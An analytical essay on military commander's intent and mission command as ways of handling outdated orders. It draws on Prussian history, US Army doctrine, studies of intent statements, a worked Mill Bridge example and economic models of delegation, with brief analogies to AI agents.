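# Commander's intent and mission command as remedies for stale instructions

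## Why do instructions go stale, and what was commander's intent meant to fix?

Commander's intent is a short statement in a military order that explains why the operation is taking place and what should be true when it is over. Subordinates rely on it when the detailed part of the order no longer fits events and no new order can arrive in time. Armies have built on it an approach called mission command, in which superiors state the result they want and why, and subordinates choose the method. Prussian officers worked out the approach in the nineteenth century, and the United States Army has borrowed from them, or from their successors, twice. Instructions also go out of date outside war, and anyone who works for a long time on instructions from an absent author eventually faces this problem. That includes an AI agent, which is an AI model that works through many steps with tools and little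 or no human input.

A stale instruction is one that was sound when it was given but no longer fits the situation in which somebody has to carry it out. Instructions go stale because of delay. A headquarters writes an order in the evening and a company carries it out the following afternoon, by which time the river may have risen or the enemy may have gone. The causes are mostly mundane. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) mentions an enemy who behaves unexpectedly, a route that becomes impassable and units that use up their supplies at an unforeseen rate.

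Instructions go stale in four ways, and a statement of purpose helps with some more than others. A sample order from *The Conduct of War*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 manual *Warfighting*, can illustrate all four. A commander tells a unit to control a bridge in order to stop the enemy from escaping across the river. Suppose one of the following then happens.

- The task has become impossible. Enemy tanks surround the bridge and the unit cannot get within a mile of it.
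- The unit has finished the task early. It reached the bridge at nine in the morning, met nobody, and has no instructions for the rest of the day.
- The task is still possible but no longer serves its purpose. Enemy engineers have floated a pontoon bridge three miles upstream and the enemy is leaving by that route. The unit can go on holding its own bridge for as long as it likes.
- The purpose itself has changed. Overnight the high command has agreed to a ceasefire under which the enemy will withdraw over the river, and the unit is now blocking a retreat that its own side wants.

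In each case a short conversation would solve the problem. The unit would report what it had found, or headquarters would report what it had decided, and a new order would replace the old one. The stale order stands because they have lost contact. An order can also go stale while the radios work, if events move faster than the commander can respond. In *Initiative and Intent* (1997), a monograph by an army major, Ryan describes a force that meets a large enemy formation on its flank with its radios working normally. The subordinates have to move before the commander can assess the situation and issue guidance, and what they do in the first few minutes shapes the next eight to twelve hours. Ryan suspects that subordinates use their initiative more often with a working radio than without one, in small decisions that nobody would think of referring to a superior.

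A unit that knows only its task has poor options in the first three cases. It can keep attacking the tanks, or hold a bridge that nobody is using. If it knows the purpose is to stop an escape, it can shell the approaches to the bridge, use the spare hours to look for fords, or march upstream. Knowing the purpose also helps it decide what to watch for. This matters most with the pontoon, because a unit concerned only with the bridge has no particular reason to send anyone three miles upstream.

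None of this helps, by itself, when the purpose has changed. In the other cases, the unit can see what has made the order obsolete and compare it with the purpose it was given. Here, the news is at headquarters, and the stated purpose is itself out of date. A unit that understands its commander's intent perfectly will then find resourceful ways to pursue the wrong goal. It may even do more harm than a unit that follows its orders literally, which would at least have left the pontoon bridge alone. The U.S. Marine Corps ranks intent above task because a changed situation can make the task obsolete while the intent is "more lasting". About the most anyone can claim for intent is that it lasts longer than the task.

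Both American services want subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels up as well as that of their immediate superior, which partly solves this problem. Suppose the unit knows that the division wanted to trap the enemy to keep reinforcements out of a certain city, and then hears from refugees that the city has fallen. The unit can work out that stopping the escape may no longer matter, because the division's task no longer serves its purpose. But this works only if some evidence of the change reaches the unit, and a decision made in a distant conference room may leave none.

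Ryan classifies the same situations by how much of the plan survives. In a crisis, only part of it has failed. For example, the team that was to clear a lane through an obstacle is late, so the unit that was to give covering fire starts clearing instead. The subordinate then needs to know everyone's role in the plan more than its ultimate purpose. In a catastrophe the whole plan has collapsed, and in an opportunity something better than the plan has turned up. For both, Ryan wants subordinates to know the overall aim and the few results on which it depends. Ryan's example of an opportunity nearly missed is Remagen, on the Rhine, in 1945. By this account, officers were so absorbed in a heavily defended bridge they had orders to seize that they almost ignored a second bridge they could simply have taken. The monograph gives the episode only a couple of sentences, so it illustrates the idea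 but doesn't prove it. In all three situations the plan changes but the aim of the whole force stays fixed, and Ryan does not consider what happens when that aim changes.

### Orders, mission orders and shared knowledge

The U.S. Army defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication by which a superior instructs a subordinate. A mission order emphasizes the results to achieve and leaves the method to the recipient. The Army treats it as a technique for writing orders rather than a separate type of document. Its model is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and then do as much damage as possible to the enemy's war resources. Grant did not prescribe a plan of campaign, preferring to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", and asked to see Sherman's plan as soon as possible.

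Commander's intent is the part of such an order that states the operation's purpose and the desired end state, the conditions that should hold when it is over. Armies have disagreed about what else it should include. Under the American definition, it exists so that subordinates can pursue the commander's results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Mission command is the wider approach, under which subordinates make decisions they would otherwise refer up the chain of command. The US Army argues that no single person in a battle knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct everything. Subordinates may still depart from orders only under conditions set out in doctrine. For several years before 2019, the Army used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a system, but its 2019 manual limited the term to the approach.

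Even a well-written order relies on what *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners hold mutually. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) explains that common ground decays because things keep changing outside one partner's view, and somebody has to keep that partner up to date. The U.S. Army likewise calls shared understanding "perishable". This is a particular problem for mission orders, which can be short because the author trusts the reader to fill in the rest. The longer the two are apart, the less safe that trust becomes.

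### From Jena to the American manual of 1982

Military accounts usually start at Jena, where Napoleon routed the Prussian army in October 1806. According to the 2019 American manual, the reformers Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and Helmuth von Moltke concluded from the defeat that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, which led to Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". Moltke is an odd inclusion, since he was a small child at the time of Jena. The manual also misdates the battle to 1809 and mistakenly calls the Franco-Prussian War "Franco-Russian".

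The historian David Stahel, drawing on German research by Stephan Leistenschneider, gives a different account in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*. He argues that Scharnhorst's reforms gave later thinkers a starting point but did not lead directly to Auftragstaktik. He traces it instead to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganising the army. A cabinet order that December attacked superiors who intervened too early, on the ground that they stopped their juniors from learning independence and took the pleasure out of the service. The order was meant to fix over-supervision in peacetime, and the passage Stahel quotes does not mention lost messengers or outdated orders.

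Breech-loading rifles then added a second reason by making dense columns suicidal. Troops spread out, and junior officers had to make decisions alone. Stahel reports that in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71 they tended not to wait long for orders, especially when a neighbouring unit seemed to need help, and that on several occasions their initiative made up for mistakes higher up. But the habit was far from universal. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in 1870, one Prussian general wrote that he had to keep telling subordinate generals to act independently.

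Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, put the argument in the form soldiers still repeat. He held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each major encounter creates a new situation, which has to be the basis for whatever comes next. A commander should therefore issue only the most essential orders, because more detailed ones describe a situation that will soon change.

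Many German officers disagreed. The so-called normal-tacticians, among them Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted standard procedures that would bind everyone. An infantry attack had become a complicated combination of massed fire and timed movement, and they did not see how it could work if every captain improvised. Stahel thinks the worry was reasonable. A subordinate who sensibly corrects one stale order may wreck a neighbour's plan that depended on it. The 1888 regulations officially favoured independence and instructed commanders to give general directions and leave room for judgement. The word Auftragstaktik appeared in print only in the following decade, and the dispute continued until the drill regulations of 1906.

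By then the idea had reached the United States. American officers had been studying the Prussian army since its victory over France, and Patterson, in *Commander's Intent* (1995), a history of the concept in American doctrine, mainly credits Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, with importing it. The Army's first Field Service Regulations, of 1905, followed Swift's teaching closely. Under them, an officer writing an order was to avoid detailed instructions, stress the object and leave the means open if the order would take a considerable time to arrive and the situation might change on the way, or if the subordinate might have to act in circumstances the writer could not completely foresee. Prussia's field service regulations of 1900 had laid down almost the same rule, and both rest on the idea that an order's details go out of date before its object does.

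In addition to the written statement, Swift wanted commanders to convey their intentions before the battle and then update them in person, by message, or through staff officers posted at key points who could issue new orders in the commander's name. This gave the scheme some way to handle a changed purpose as well, because it included people whose job was to communicate the new one.

Enthusiasm for intent has since varied inversely with the quality of communications, roughly as one would expect of a remedy for lost contact. Stahel notes that between the world wars, German officers asked whether radio had removed the problem that Auftragstaktik was meant to solve. Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War found little Auftragstaktik at the lower tactical levels, partly because senior commanders could now lead so closely. A German training document of 1944 put the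 proportions at 5 per cent deviation from the order and 95 per cent adherence. Something similar may have happened to the Americans in Vietnam, where battalion commanders and their superiors could hover over a company's fight in a helicopter and direct it by radio. Patterson suggests that this explains why the process of conveying intentions dropped out of the manuals, but concedes that there is no direct evidence.

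Commander's intent returned to Army doctrine in August 1982, in the edition of the manual *Operations* that introduced AirLand Battle, a doctrine for fast, dispersed fighting in central Europe. Huba Wass de Czege, the lieutenant colonel who led the drafting, had written a full definition, but the published text mentioned intent only in a section on mission orders. Wording close to his draft did not appear until the 1986 edition. Wass de Czege had taken the concept from the German army doctrine of the time and had not read Swift. Patterson therefore concludes that the Army had rediscovered one of its own earlier ideas.

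On Patterson's reading, the manuals of the 1980s and early 1990s that rediscovered commander's intent treated it as something a commander writes at the start of an operation and subordinates consult until the end, with no apparent provision for revising it once the fighting has begun. The 2019 manual partly repairs this by requiring commanders and subordinates to keep talking so that their understanding stays current. A unit that has lost contact cannot do that, so it has no way of finding out if the purpose has changed.

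## What does a statement of intent contain?

Suppose that a battalion commander needs a company to hold a bridge. A bare order would give the task and nothing else:

> B Company will hold Mill Bridge from 0600 on Tuesday until another unit takes over.

With intent added, the order might read like this:

> B Company will hold Mill Bridge from 0600 on Tuesday until another unit takes over, so that the brigade's tanks can cross the river. My intent is as follows. The brigade must relieve the garrison at Carrow by Wednesday night, and our part is to get its tanks over the river in time. The battalion must keep open one crossing that can bear a tank, so the brigade does not have to wait for engineers. It must also keep enemy observers off the east ridge, so nobody shells the tanks while they queue. When we have finished, the tanks and their supply trucks will be across, the enemy will be unable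 to fire on the crossing, and the battalion will be ready to follow.

Both orders are invented. The longer one uses the three elements the U.S. Army suggests: purpose, key tasks and end state. Commanders may set these out in whatever form suits the situation. They should write the statement themselves, deliver it in person if they can, and keep it to about a paragraph.

The purpose in an intent statement is broader than the "so that" attached to the task. B Company holds the bridge so that tanks can cross the river, and the brigade wants them across to save a garrison. The Army asks for the wider reason, which connects a unit's operation to the next higher commander's goal. When the plan fails, subordinates can test any substitute against that reason. If the tanks cannot arrive before Thursday, for instance, the company commander can see that holding the bridge will not help the garrison.

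Key tasks are the few things the force as a whole must do to reach the end state. They are not assigned to particular units, and nobody in the order above has the job of going up the ridge. If the plan breaks down, any company near the ridge with time to spare can infer that it ought to clear it. The U.S. Army also wants each key task to have a stated purpose, which is sensible because a key task can go stale too. How long it lasts depends on the wording. Unlike "keep Mill Bridge open", "keep open one crossing that can bear a tank" still applies if Mill Bridge is lost. The Army's own examples include both terrain the force must control and an effect it must have on the enemy, and tasks tied to terrain seem more likely to go stale.

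The end state is a set of conditions, typically covering the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians. It gives subordinates a stopping point, which they cannot get from the purpose alone. A company at a crossing that knew only that the brigade wanted to get its tanks across might leave after the last tank had passed, stranding the fuel trucks behind it.

These rules come from the Army's 2019 manual, ADP 6-0, which still appears to be in force. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, lists the July 2019 edition as current. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) treated ADP 6-0 and its seven principles as current Army doctrine as recently as October. Neither source is an official register, so the manual may have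 been replaced very recently.

Other forces include different elements in the statement. In *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), a collection of research from several countries, the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn defines intent as the desired end state plus the acceptable risk. Many formats also include the method, an outline of how the force will achieve the end state. Critics object that including the method distracts from the goal and discourages initiative.

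Guidance on risk can be the most useful part of a statement of intent. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz sent two subordinate admirals a letter about when to commit their ships. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Shafley, a US Navy captain, admires the letter for doing this in five sentences. In Shafley's paraphrase, the admirals were to avoid attacking unless they knew they could win. That instruction guided a decision that nobody could have made for them in advance, though it was neither a purpose nor an end state.

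### Two levels up and two levels down

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to know the intent two levels up. If the battalion's whole plan collapses, B Company's commander can still work towards the brigade commander's intent. The Army also wants each commander's statement to fit within that higher intent, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember the statement without the order in front of them.

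Understanding the intent of the commander two levels up also helps neighbouring units cooperate. For two platoons from different companies, the lowest shared commander is the battalion commander. If they meet at a crossroads with their radios dead, the battalion commander's intent may be the only guidance both have received. If each company commander's intent fits the battalion commander's, both platoons can follow that guidance without going against what their own company commanders wanted.

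The requirement that the statement reach two levels down is mostly a limit on length, because each level retells it to the next. Horn, writing in Stouffer and Farley, recalls that his unit was on standby after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he gave his company commanders detailed orders covering the situation, the probable tasks and how soon they might have to move. Months later he found that one platoon commander had passed these on as three lines: no idea what's happening, be prepared to move, could be security work anywhere. Horn concluded that commanders must keep repeating their intent at every level. But by his own account the unit's only source of news was CNN, so the platoon commander had some reason to say that he had no idea what was happening.

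### What real statements contain

In the early 1990s Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, and two colleagues studied 35 intent statements that American officers had written during brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center in California. With the help of seven experienced army officers, Klein derived a generic script of seven components. He then divided the statements into short blocks of text and recorded which component each belonged to. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, compared these results with an Australian and a British survey. The table gives Stewart's rankings, with an example of each component for Mill Bridge. It has eight rows because Stewart split Klein's "mission objective" from the "image of the desired outcome" to match the surveys.

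| Component | At Mill Bridge | 35 US statements | 76 Australian officers | 103 British personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (higher-level goals) | Relieve the garrison | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Mission objective | Get the tanks over the river | 1= | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | Tanks and trucks across, crossing safe from fire | 1= | 2 | 1 |
| Plan sequence | Company takes bridge, tanks cross, battalion follows | 3 | 4 | 3 |
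| Rationale for the plan | The ford was too deep for tanks | 4 | 7 | – |
| Key decisions | When to send the tanks another way | 6 | 5 | – |
| Anti-goals | A destroyed bridge | 8 | 8 | – |
| Constraints and considerations | No shelling of the village | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The American ranks reflect how many statements contained each component, and the other ranks reflect how important people thought it was. A dash means the British respondents produced no equivalent category.

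Two of Klein's components have no obvious place among the Army's three elements, and both would help B Company. The battalion commander could add them in two sentences: "We are using Mill Bridge because the ford at Ashby was too deep for tanks on Sunday. I do not want the bridge destroyed, even to keep it from the enemy." The first sentence gives the rationale for the plan and the assumption it depends on, so anyone who notices the river falling can see that the choice of bridge may be out of date. The second is an anti-goal, an outcome the commander wants to avoid even if the task is achieved. Subordinates who choose their own methods need anti-goals more than those who follow a script, since they may choose a method their commander would hate.

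All but one of the 35 statements included the objective or desired outcome. Only eight included anything about higher-level goals, even though American practice already required commanders to understand the plan two levels up. Klein suspected that this was partly because the exercises did not represent any division or corps activity. That would explain why a brigade commander had little to say about higher goals, but it is less convincing for a battalion commander in a brigade exercise. More than a third of the content was detail about the plan, which Klein thought excessive because the plan belongs elsewhere in the order.

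Stewart points out that the Australian and British surveys measured opinion, while Klein looked at what officers actually wrote. P. J. Murphy asked 76 Australian army officers to rate the importance of each component on a six-point scale, and they put the higher purpose third. J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British personnel, nearly all from the army, what information an intent statement should contain, and purpose came fourth. These rankings don't establish that either army does better in practice, because officers can sincerely believe in stating the higher purpose and still leave it out when they are tired. Nobody in Stewart's review had counted the components of British or Australian orders, and a count might have given results much like Klein's. Some of Molloy's respondents were also unsure whether they were describing the intent statement or the whole order.

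A smaller survey by A. D. Firth gives a fairer comparison, because officers in both armies answered the same question. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders: the task they had been given, its purpose, or the higher commander's intent. More than 80 per cent of the British chose intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. Stewart suspects that even in this survey the two groups may have meant different things by "intent".

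Commanders who try to be thorough tend to put too much of the plan into the statement of intent. One brigade commander at the National Training Center, who took pride in writing intent by the book, produced a statement of well over 200 words. It opened with a purpose, protecting the corps's rear and the build-up of forces behind it, and closed with an end state. More than half of the text in between described method. It specified which infantry would slip through to secure a particular hill, how the main force would pin and envelop the enemy's advance guard, and where artillery, aircraft and mines would drive the survivors. A battalion that failed at any of these tasks would have failed its commander's intent, even if the corps's rear had stayed safe.

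At a later briefing in the same series of exercises, one of the brigade commander's battalion commanders asked him to clarify the unit's mission. Somewhat exasperated, he told him to take care of one thing, because if he got it wrong another task force would not be able to get through. That gave the battalion a priority and a reason in a few seconds. The battalion could also tell from it that the job would stop mattering once the other force was through or had gone another way. The answer lacked an end state and concerned a later order, so it does not replace the written statement. But it suggests why the Army prefers commanders to deliver their intent in person, since the brigade commander only put his clearly when somebody asked.

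Statements also grow because commanders copy from higher-level statements or delegate the writing to their staffs. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, an account of training exercises, US Army captain Dotterer blames company commanders who try to reflect everything in the brigade's and battalion's statements. Shafley blames staffs. While commanding a destroyer squadron, he worked with planners on orders that included purpose, method, information requirements and acceptable risk, but he still summarised each one afterwards in plain language for the other commanders.

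Dotterer's remedy is to complete the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must…". This produces a short statement, but the natural way to finish it is with a task. The sentence also needs a "so that" clause giving the task's purpose. A company commander who writes only "we must hold Mill Bridge" identifies the priority but doesn't help subordinates decide what to do if holding the bridge becomes pointless.

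### Boundaries and solutions

A deeper reason for all that detail in plans is that armies disagree about what intent is for. In 1995 David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two scholars of command, arranged national approaches on a spectrum. At one end they put the Chinese and former Soviet armies, which controlled subordinates through regular, detailed orders. At the other they put the Israeli army and the German army of the Second World War, which gave subordinates a mission and then left them largely to themselves. Commanders in between issue directives based on objectives, which can either set the limits of a problem or lay out its solution.

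A directive that bounds a problem states the objective in general terms and lets subordinates find any solution that fits. Alberts and Hayes associated this approach with the British. A directive that solves a problem also sets out in some detail how to reach the objective, which they took to be American practice since the Second World War. They estimated that these directives were often three times as detailed. General Wesley Clark gave the contrast some support when he wrote, after clashing with his British subordinate Mike Jackson in Kosovo, that the American military had always aspired to the British model but had "seldom seemed to attain it".

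Stewart suggests that this would explain Klein's results. Soldiers who have little freedom over how to reach an objective have little use for the wider context, so their commanders leave it out. Researchers who test whether subordinates have understood an intent make the same assumption if they count a decision as correct only when it matches the commander's. Stewart offers all this as speculation, and the evidence for a national difference is thin: one set of exercise orders, a few surveys, and an argument between two generals.

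The distinction is useful whichever army it fits. A solution, like any detailed order, usually goes stale sooner than a boundary. "Get the tanks across by Wednesday night without destroying the bridge" remains good guidance through many changes that would ruin a timetable. The drawback of a boundary is that nobody, including the neighbouring companies, can predict exactly what B Company will do. Solving makes coordination easier, and Stewart declines to call either approach superior.

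### What the commander leaves unsaid

A four-sentence statement of intent leaves a great deal out. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, use "explicit intent" for the written order and whatever people say about it in briefings, questions and answers. Implicit intent is the much larger body of unstated expectations that give the statement its meaning. They compare the two to the visible and hidden parts of an iceberg.

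As Stouffer and Farley describe the scheme, implicit intent has three layers. The personal layer comes from an individual's own experience, the military layer from doctrine and tradition, and the cultural layer from the values of the surrounding society. When B Company's commander reads "hold", he knows from military training to dig trenches and post sentries. From two years of working for the battalion commander, he may also know that his superior dislikes heavy losses for small gains. Because the two share a culture, the battalion commander doesn't need to add that the company should not use the villagers as shields. Pigeau and McCann say a commander and subordinate have common intent to the extent that they share both the explicit intent and the relevant implicit intent.

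McCann and Pigeau also picture every possible response to a military problem as a large box. Most of these responses are illegal, unethical or unprofessional. The commander's intent is a small region within what remains, and it contains several acceptable solutions. In Stewart's reading, subordinates in a problem-bounding army have to work out the boundaries of that region, while those in a problem-solving army have to find the particular solution the commander had in mind. Since the written statement gives only part of the boundary, subordinates must infer the rest from what they already know. This makes problem-bounding hard to use with strangers, whether coalition partners or AI agents.

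The iceberg is a helpful picture, but researchers have not shown that it is accurate. Contributors to Stouffer and Farley point out that no evidence shows that the three layers differ in influence as neatly as the diagram implies, and that the layers are hard to separate because armies form within cultures. They also warn of a circular argument, because Pigeau and McCann define command and control as establishing common intent to coordinate action. The claim that common intent improves command therefore means little until somebody can measure the two separately.

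### The bridge when the order goes stale

We can now test the two orders for Mill Bridge against the four ways an instruction goes stale. In each case, the company has lost contact with headquarters, and the order with intent includes the extra sentences about the ford and about not destroying the bridge.

The task might become impossible, for example if the company arrives to find that the enemy has blown out the middle of the bridge. A commander who has only the order can occupy both ends or keep trying the radio. A commander who also has the intent knows that the battalion needs any crossing that can bear a tank, and that it rejected the ford only because the water was too high on Sunday. A patrol can then measure the ford's depth, and if it is now shallow enough, the company can secure it and send a runner to redirect the tanks.

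Or the company might finish early. The last tank crosses at ten in the morning and nobody comes to take over. A company given only the order reasonably stays where it is. One that also knows the intended end state can see that the supply trucks haven't arrived and that enemy guns can still reach the crossing, so it leaves a platoon at the bridge and sends the rest up the ridge.

The task might also stop serving its purpose. Another company might capture an undefended bridge four miles north, and B Company might see dust from the tanks heading that way. If its commander has only the bare order, B Company may lose half its soldiers defending a bridge that nobody needs. A statement of intent lets the commander see that the northern crossing now matters more, but it leaves open whether the brigade would like a second crossing in reserve. An officer who had trained with this brigade would probably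 know, but a newcomer would have to guess.

Finally, the purpose might change. At midnight the garrison surrenders, and the brigade decides to defend the near bank instead. It now wants Mill Bridge destroyed as soon as possible, but the news does not reach B Company. By dawn on Wednesday the enemy is about to overrun the company. A company with only the bare order might well blow up the bridge as it leaves, which would happen to serve the new purpose. The company with intent leaves the bridge standing, because its commander has said that he does not want it destroyed, and the enemy drives across.

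An expiry date might have prevented this, but rewording the purpose, key tasks or end state would not have. Neither the Army's three elements nor Klein's seven components include a time after which subordinates should stop trusting the purpose unless somebody confirms it, although a commander could easily add one. The Wednesday-night deadline partly serves as an expiry date, but in this case it comes about twelve hours too late.

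## When should a subordinate depart from an order?

B Company's commander knew from the intent what else his company could do at Mill Bridge, but not whether he was entitled to do it. Under the principle of disciplined initiative in American doctrine, subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act within the commander's intent and report what they have done. The U.S. Army says they are "required, not just permitted" to do this.

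The manual spreads its conditions over several paragraphs. Put in sequence, they come to four tests.

1. Do the orders still suit the situation? If so, the subordinate follows them. They may not if the enemy does something unforeseen, if a new or worse threat appears, or if a "golden opportunity" offers a better chance of success than the plan.
2. Would the proposed action further the higher commander's intent? If not, the subordinate has no authority to take it.
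3. Does the benefit outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation?
4. Is there time to ask? If so, the subordinate describes the situation to the commander and recommends an action. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, must act alone.

The third test is the hardest to apply. Suppose B Company is holding Mill Bridge at four in the morning when a patrol finds that the enemy's observers have left the east ridge. Keeping observers off that ridge is one of the battalion's key tasks, and the company can spare a platoon to occupy it. The company commander does not know that the battalion's artillery has orders to shell the ridge at five. He can judge the benefit of occupying the ridge better than anyone, but the risk depends on other people's plans. Ryan makes the same point, citing the management writer Peter Senge's warning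 that local decision makers tend not to see how their actions affect people elsewhere.

The Army wants subordinates to ask when they can, because a minute on the radio could save a platoon. Its manual adds that subordinates who cannot decide whether to call the commander or seize a passing opportunity should act, provided they can do so within the commander's intent. This rule settles doubt about whether to wait, but it doesn't help a subordinate who is unsure what the commander wanted.

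The preference for action dates back at least to the Army's 1941 field regulations, which warned every soldier that inaction and neglected opportunities would be judged more harshly than an error of judgement. (Developers often give AI agents the opposite default of stopping to ask.) Preferring action makes sense in battle, where waiting is also a decision and often a bad one, but less so when the action is irreversible. If the company wrongly occupies the ridge, it can withdraw, at least until five o'clock, but it cannot restore a bridge it has blown up.

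A subordinate still has a duty to report after acting. A report lets the commander work out what the change means for the rest of the force and send support. Without one, headquarters keeps planning as if the whole company were at the bridge, so its next orders are already stale when they arrive. The Army wants reporting to be a habit well before any emergency. Whenever possible, subordinates should say what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it.

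None of this works if subordinates are afraid to depart from an order. Ryan lists three things a commander must arrange beforehand: subordinates who are willing and able to act, the authority for them to do so, and enough information for them to choose a useful direction. The Army adds that commanders should accept honest mistakes in training. An officer who was reprimanded for departing from orders will probably decide next time that the orders still suit the situation, even when they don't.

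### Tight and loose control

Commanders also decide in advance how much room to leave subordinates. The U.S. Army calls this choosing the level of control, and wants commanders to keep reassessing it. Risk, legal or ethical ambiguity, and a need for several units to act in close sequence favour tighter control. Good training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding favour looser control.

In the manual's examples, the right level of control depends mostly on timing. The manual recommends more centralised control when engineers, armour and infantry breach an obstacle together, and for air assaults and river crossings. It recommends less for a pursuit, or for an advance to find the enemy, because units depend less on one another and meet more unplanned opportunities. The right level can also change within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but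 the ground fighting afterwards needs less detailed control.

By this standard the battalion should control Mill Bridge fairly tightly, since tanks, engineers and artillery all have to fit around one crossing. Under tight control, subordinates still have a duty to act when an order stops making sense, but departing from it is likely to disrupt more people's plans. The Army also expects commanders to identify the decisions they alone may make, and destroying a bridge is an obvious candidate.

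### How old must an order be?

A simple model can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the best action for a company at any moment is a point on a line. The order matches that point when the commander writes it, but events then move the point back and forth at random. Let the hourly loss from doing the wrong thing be the square of the distance between the company's action and the best one. In a random walk, the average squared distance (the variance) grows in proportion to time. If it grows by *s* every hour, the average loss from obeying an order that is *t* hours old is *s* × *t* units an hour.

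A company that acts on its own judgement avoids this cost because it responds to the situation as it is now. But it may go wrong in other ways. It may misread the commander's purpose, at an average cost of *b* points an hour, or misjudge the situation, at a cost of *e*. It also loses some coordination with other units, at a cost of *c*. If the two kinds of misjudgement are independent and equally likely to err in either direction, the costs simply add up. Departing from the order therefore pays once

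*t* > (*b* + *e* + *c*) / *s*.

Suppose *e* is 4, *c* is 8, and *b* is 6 with a vague statement of intent or 2 with a clear one. The table shows how old an order must be before the company does better without it.

| | Vague intent (*b* = 6) | Clear intent (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow battle (*s* = 2) | 9 hours | 7 hours |
| Fast battle (*s* = 6) | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A company with a clearer intent should depart from an order sooner because it is less likely to make things worse by acting. The benefit depends on how often headquarters gets through. In the slow battle, if a fresh and accurate order arrives every six hours, no order gets old enough to abandon, and the clear intent has no benefit. If orders arrive every eight hours, the company with the clear intent uses its own judgement for the last hour and saves one point out of 64.

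If orders arrive only once a day, the difference is large. The company with the vague intent loses 81 points over the nine hours it obeys, then 18 points an hour for the fifteen hours it acts alone, for a total of 351. The company with the clear intent loses 49 points over the seven hours it obeys, then 14 points an hour for the seventeen hours it acts alone, for a total of 287. Armies that lost interest in intent as their radios improved may have reasoned in roughly this way.

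The model uses the order's age as a substitute for knowing what has changed. A commander who can see that a bridge is gone does not need the order's age to tell him that conditions have changed. Age is a better guide to changes he cannot see, such as where neighbouring companies have moved since the last message.

The model has a more serious weakness when the commander's purpose changes. The simplest way to include such a change is to add the same amount to the harm from obeying and the harm from acting alone, which doesn't change when the subordinate should depart from the order. The model therefore doesn't show that acting on intent might do more harm than obeying, as happened when B Company left the bridge standing for the enemy.

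### What the economics of delegation adds

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a "principal" has authority and a better-informed "agent" has somewhat different aims. The principal can ask the agent for advice and then decide, or can let the agent decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the principal should delegate unless the conflict between their aims is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the situation. Foerster and Habermacher describe the trade-off as losing information versus losing control. The illustration above makes the same comparison, with *s* × *t* in place of the principal's uncertainty and *b* in place of the conflict.

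A recent banking study fits the prediction. *Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Lambert and Wagner, 2025) examined a reform that moved decisions about supervising some bank branches to a lower level of the hierarchy. Supervisors then got better at detecting misconduct and judging how serious it was, and they improved more where local conditions were more uncertain. Because bank supervisors can telephone head office, the study supports the argument about local knowledge more than the argument about lost contact.

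The economists' agent wants something the principal does not and shades the advice accordingly, while a loyal officer who has misread the intent reports honestly but is mistaken. Another of Dessein's results, that a principal who keeps a right of veto usually ends up worse off unless the conflict is extreme, is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem against the Army's habit of announcing an action and proceeding unless the commander forbids it. An agent with a private agenda has reason to tailor proposals to get past a veto, but an honest subordinate does not, so the commander's veto is mostly an easy way to catch a misunderstanding.

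The case for delegating can also fail when the chain of command is longer. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make those reports more useful, and at some levels of disagreement the minister does better to keep the decision than to delegate it.

Coordination is the subject of Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* They imagine a firm with two divisions, each run by a manager who alone knows its local conditions. If *θ*₁ stands for conditions in the first division, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the two managers' decisions, the first division loses

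(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

The first term is the loss when a decision does not fit local conditions, and the second is the loss when decisions do not fit each other. *δ* measures how much the second loss matters. The managers are always better at limiting the first loss and headquarters is always better at limiting the second, so it seems that headquarters should take over once *δ* is large enough.

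Alonso and colleagues show that local control can work better than central control even when coordination is very important. As coordination becomes more important, managers exaggerate more when they report to headquarters, because they expect it to impose a compromise, but they become franker with each other, because each needs to anticipate what the other will do. Central control does better only when coordination matters a great deal and the managers also strongly favour their own divisions. If each manager gives their own division more than half but less than about 61 per cent of the weight, local control does better however important coordination is.

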